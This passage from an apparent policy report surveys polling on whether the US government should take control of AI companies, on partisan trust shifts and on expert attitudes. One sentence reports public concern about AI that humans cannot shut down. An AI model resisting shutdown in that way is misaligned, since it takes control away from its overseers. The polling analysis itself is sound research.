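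No national poll appears to have asked whether the government should "nationalise" the AI companies. Two polls from August 2025, when the government was taking its stake in Intel, give some idea of how people might answer a blunter question. Napolitan News Service's *Just 23% Say It Is Appropriate for Government To Take Significant Ownership* (2025) reported that 56 per cent of voters disapproved of the federal government taking a significant stake in "a private company". The Washington Times (2025) reported a Plymouth Union Public poll in which 62 per cent thought the government "should have a stake" in national-security firms that receive taxpayer support. The second question gave a reason for the stake and presented it as a fair exchange, and advocates of a future takeover will probably want to use similar wording.

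### Party and the word "government"

Answers to survey questions about "the government" partly reflect views of the president. AIPI told voters that the federal government had been working with AI companies to test models, gave arguments on both sides, and asked whether they supported this. 65 per cent of Republicans and 56 per cent of Democrats did. A later question asked voters to choose between light-touch oversight and a formal safety review, which it compared to the way regulators review new drugs. Republican support for the review was almost the same, at 64 per cent, but Democratic support was higher, at 76 per cent. Democrats plausibly thought of Trump when answering the first question and of a drug regulator when answering the second, though the different question formats could also explain the change.

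Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) found a similar reversal in confidence that the government can regulate AI effectively. Yet Democrats are also the most likely to say the government has regulated AI too little. If a Democrat wins the White House in 2028, the parties might well swap places on trust, as they have on other subjects, and Democrats might see a takeover they would have feared under Trump as safer.

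### Trust in governments and companies

Pew's February survey found that 67 per cent of adults had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 59 per cent had little or none in companies to develop and use it responsibly, according to TNW's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026). In Fox News polls, the share confident that the government can regulate AI properly was 39 per cent in 2023 and 36 per cent in January 2026, according to RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026). This small fall could be noise.

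Opinion of the technology industry has changed much more. In 2019, 58 per cent of voters told Fox that big government was the greater threat to the country's future, and 35 per cent said big tech. In 2026, 52 per cent said big tech and 47 per cent said big government, according to Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* (2026). This is some of the best survey evidence for Alex Karp's warning that the companies' own talk is leading to their nationalisation. People also doubt the companies' motives when they ask for rules. In Verasight's June survey, 43 per cent thought the industry's proposals were mainly designed to benefit the companies, and 9 per cent to protect the public. David Sacks presumably shares the view of the 43 per cent, though most of them want more regulation than he does.

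AI specialists are only slightly more trusting than the public. In 2024 Pew surveyed about 1,000 experts in the United States, recruited through AI conferences. A little over half lacked confidence in the government to regulate AI, and a similar share lacked confidence in the companies. In an older survey of 524 machine-learning researchers, published by Baobao Zhang and colleagues in 2021, respondents trusted international and scientific organisations most to shape AI in the public interest. They had moderate trust in most Western technology companies and little in national militaries. That survey predates ChatGPT, and many researchers have since joined labs that sell to the Pentagon. But if the attitude has lasted, it would make a military-run project harder to staff. Neither survey asked who should own or direct an AGI project, so neither shows whether experts would support a government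 takeover or prefer to leave the labs alone.

Outside the United States, the available surveys measure people's feelings about AI more than their views on what governments should do. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites a survey by the polling company Ipsos in many countries, in which 52 per cent of people said AI products made them nervous and 59 per cent thought the benefits outweighed the drawbacks, up from 55 per cent in 2024. People who are nervous might want a state-run lab, stricter rules for private labs, or fewer AI products.

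### Wanting control and expecting it

None of these polls asked whether people expect the government to take over AI development. CBS News (2026) came closest, asking 2,064 adults in a YouGov survey on 13–15 May whether US government policy would make sure that people use AI in appropriate ways. Overall, 67 per cent said it probably or certainly would not. Among Democrats the figure was 80 per cent, while 52 per cent of Republicans thought that it would.

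This is a poor substitute for a question about a takeover, because a person who expected Washington to seize OpenAI and run it badly would also answer "will not". The CBS figures do show that many people who want the government to act don't expect it to act well. Two other polls give a rough minimum for the share of adults who hold both views. In February and March, 65 per cent of adults told Annenberg that the government had regulated too little, and in February 67 per cent told Pew they had little confidence in its ability to regulate. The two groups must therefore share at least 65 + 67 − 100 = 32 per cent of adults.

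The public's reasons for wanting control also differ from Aschenbrenner's. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that about eight in ten adults told AP-NORC it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Nearly as many said the same about protecting workers, and slightly under half about competing with China. In Verasight's survey, 46 per cent were very concerned about AI that humans can't shut down, and 25 per cent about falling behind China. Concern about rivals can be higher when the question is about them obtaining AI rather than getting ahead in it. When AIPI offered a choice between keeping AI out of the hands of America's enemies and giving developers freedom to innovate, 71 per cent chose the former.

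The policy specialists in the IAPS workshop estimated the chance of a government-led project but did not say whether they wanted one.
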